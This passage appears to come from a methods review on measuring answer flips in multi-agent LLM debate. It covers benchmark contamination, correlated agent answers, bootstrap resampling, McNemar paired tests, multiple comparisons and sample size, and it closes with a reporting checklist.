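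Memorisation could affect flips in at least three ways, though these are plausible inferences rather than measured results. First, it could raise initial accuracy, which leaves less room for beneficial flips and raises the break-even ratio. Second, it could make agents hold on to their answers more firmly. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has memorised the answers to 20 and correctly answers 60% of the other 80. If peers overturn 15% of its worked-out correct answers but only 3% of its memorised ones, the overall harmful flip rate is 11.5%, which underestimates how easily peers sway the model on new questions. Third, memorisation could make an agent easier to sway, because it may remember an answer but not the reasons for it.

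Finally, contamination could make agents' answers more alike. Models trained on the same flawed copy of a benchmark may all learn its wrong answers, and their agreement would then count as correct when scored against the same key.

Comparing debate with self-revision on the same questions doesn't remove the problem. Both methods start with the same memorised answers, so neither has an obvious advantage, but their results have little room to differ on those questions. Memorised questions could therefore hide a real benefit or harm of debate.

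GSM-Hard changes the numbers in GSM8K's grade-school problems, which makes memorised GSM8K answers useless. *The Cost of Consensus* claims that GSM-Hard neutralises contamination because it "dynamically replaces numbers", but it is a fixed, public set from a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues, so later models may have trained on it. They may also have learned how to solve the original problems, which would still help them after the numbers change.

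The low scores of single agents on GSM-Hard suggest that these models had not memorised many of the answers, though other models may have. Bertalanič and Fortuna removed 183 of 1,200 questions because the stored answer wasn't a usable whole number. This makes automatic scoring easier but doesn't remove whole-number answers that are wrong.

They also shuffled the answer options in MMLU-Hard, mainly to counter models' preference for certain letters. Shuffling makes a memorised letter useless, although a model may still recognise the text of the right option. Two agents that both answer B may mean different options unless all agents see a question's options in the same order or the program converts letters to option text before comparing answers.

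A more direct test would compare flip rates on old questions with those on questions written after the models' training ended, or on altered versions of the old questions with recalculated answers. Altered questions can be harder, as GSM-Hard's are because of their large numbers, so the comparison should match questions by how often the agents get them right alone. Even then, a difference would only suggest contamination, because memorisation is one reason the old questions are easier.

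### Five agents on one question are not five separate tests

An experiment with five agents and 200 questions produces 1,000 initial answers, but fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Agents tend to succeed or fail on the same questions, and they flip together when they read the same persuasive mistake. If m agents answer each question and their results have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of:

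1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 1,000 answers then carry about as much information as 333 independent ones, and a margin of error calculated as if all 1,000 were independent will be too narrow.

A simple solution is to resample whole questions. Hao and colleagues drew 1,040 questions at random, with replacement, from their 1,040 split questions. They kept all the agents' results for each question drawn, recalculated the rate of strict conformity, and repeated the process 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated rates ran from 27.5% to 31.2%, around an estimate of 29.3%. Treating the pairs as independent would have given a range of about 27.7% to 30.9%. The difference is modest here, but it could be much larger in a debate with more agents that tend to change their answers together.

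*The Cost of Consensus* appears to calculate its margins of error as if the agents' answers were independent. It reports a harmful flip rate of 6.9% for Qwen on GSM-Hard, with a margin of 0.4 points. The usual formula gives about the same margin for 17,000 independent answers, which is roughly the number of correct answers across ten agents, three runs and 1,017 questions. The true uncertainty must be larger if the agents' results on the same question are correlated.

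### Comparing conditions on the same questions

When two methods answer the same questions, most questions have the same result under both and say nothing about which is better. A paired test uses only those on which the results differ. McNemar's test, the usual choice, takes the number b that only one method gets right and the number c that only the other gets right, and calculates:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

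A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, self-revision corrected 130 majority answers that were wrong in a vote on the initial answers, and made 75 correct ones wrong. This gives a value of 14.2, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Reading peers' full reasoning then corrected 107 majority answers that were wrong after self-revision, and made 107 correct ones wrong. The two methods therefore had equal scores, even though one was right and the other wrong on 214 questions.

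Pairing also makes the result more precise. The 95% interval around that zero difference extended 0.59 points either side. If the two conditions had used separate sets of 4,900 questions, it would have extended about 1.7 points.

When an experiment repeats the same questions over several runs, the experimenter should average each question's results across runs before comparing methods. Repeated runs are worth doing because a single run could be very misleading. Ministral's self-revising teams, for example, scored 44%, 55% and 46% on the same 100 GSM-Hard questions. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't ensure identical results, since repeated GPT-4o answers to the same GPQA prompt differed in 22.4% of the pairs that Hao and colleagues compared.

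Making many comparisons increases the chance of a false positive. *The Cost of Consensus* compares debate with whichever of two controls scored higher in each case, which favours the control because the higher of two noisy scores is partly due to luck. The paper's strongest results hold after correcting for six comparisons, but that correction doesn't account for choosing the control after seeing the scores. Naming one control in advance would have been better.

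*Understanding Communication Failures* takes more care by comparing systems on the same questions, accounting for correlation between results on the same question, and limiting the expected share of false findings among those it reports as significant. Using this method, it found that giving agents a search tool reduced failures on two benchmarks from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

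Detecting a small difference between methods takes a large sample. Suppose debate is right and self-revision is wrong on 5% of questions, the reverse is true on 3%, and the two methods have the same result on the rest. An experimenter would need about 1,600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this two-point advantage. With 100 questions, the expected counts are five and three, and chance could easily reverse them.

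Even if no flips occur in n independent cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. For example, Gemini 3 Flash abandoned none of its 184 correct judgements in the debate-judging study described earlier, which is still compatible with a true flip rate of 1.6%.

### A reporting checklist

A report on answer flips should include:

- **Counts:** the number of correct-to-correct, harmful, beneficial and wrong-to-wrong transitions, for each model and for the group's answer, with the denominator of every rate.
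- **Extraction:** the exact patterns or judge prompt, the token limit, and the results of a hand check in each round and condition.
- **Missing answers:** the number of unreadable outputs by round and condition, how the experimenter scored them, and any questions that dropped out. Hao and colleagues, for instance, disclose that eight of their 1,048 split questions had no second-round records.
- **Answer key:** the benchmark's version, and an audit that covers flips in both directions, wrong consensus and a random sample of unchanged answers.
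- **Contamination:** when the questions became public, when each model's training data ended (if known), and results on new questions where possible.
- **Runs:** the models' exact versions, temperatures and random seeds, and the score of each run as well as the average.
- **Uncertainty:** intervals from resampling whole questions, paired tests, and the number of comparisons tried.
- **Raw data:** every response in full, so that other researchers can extract the answers again.
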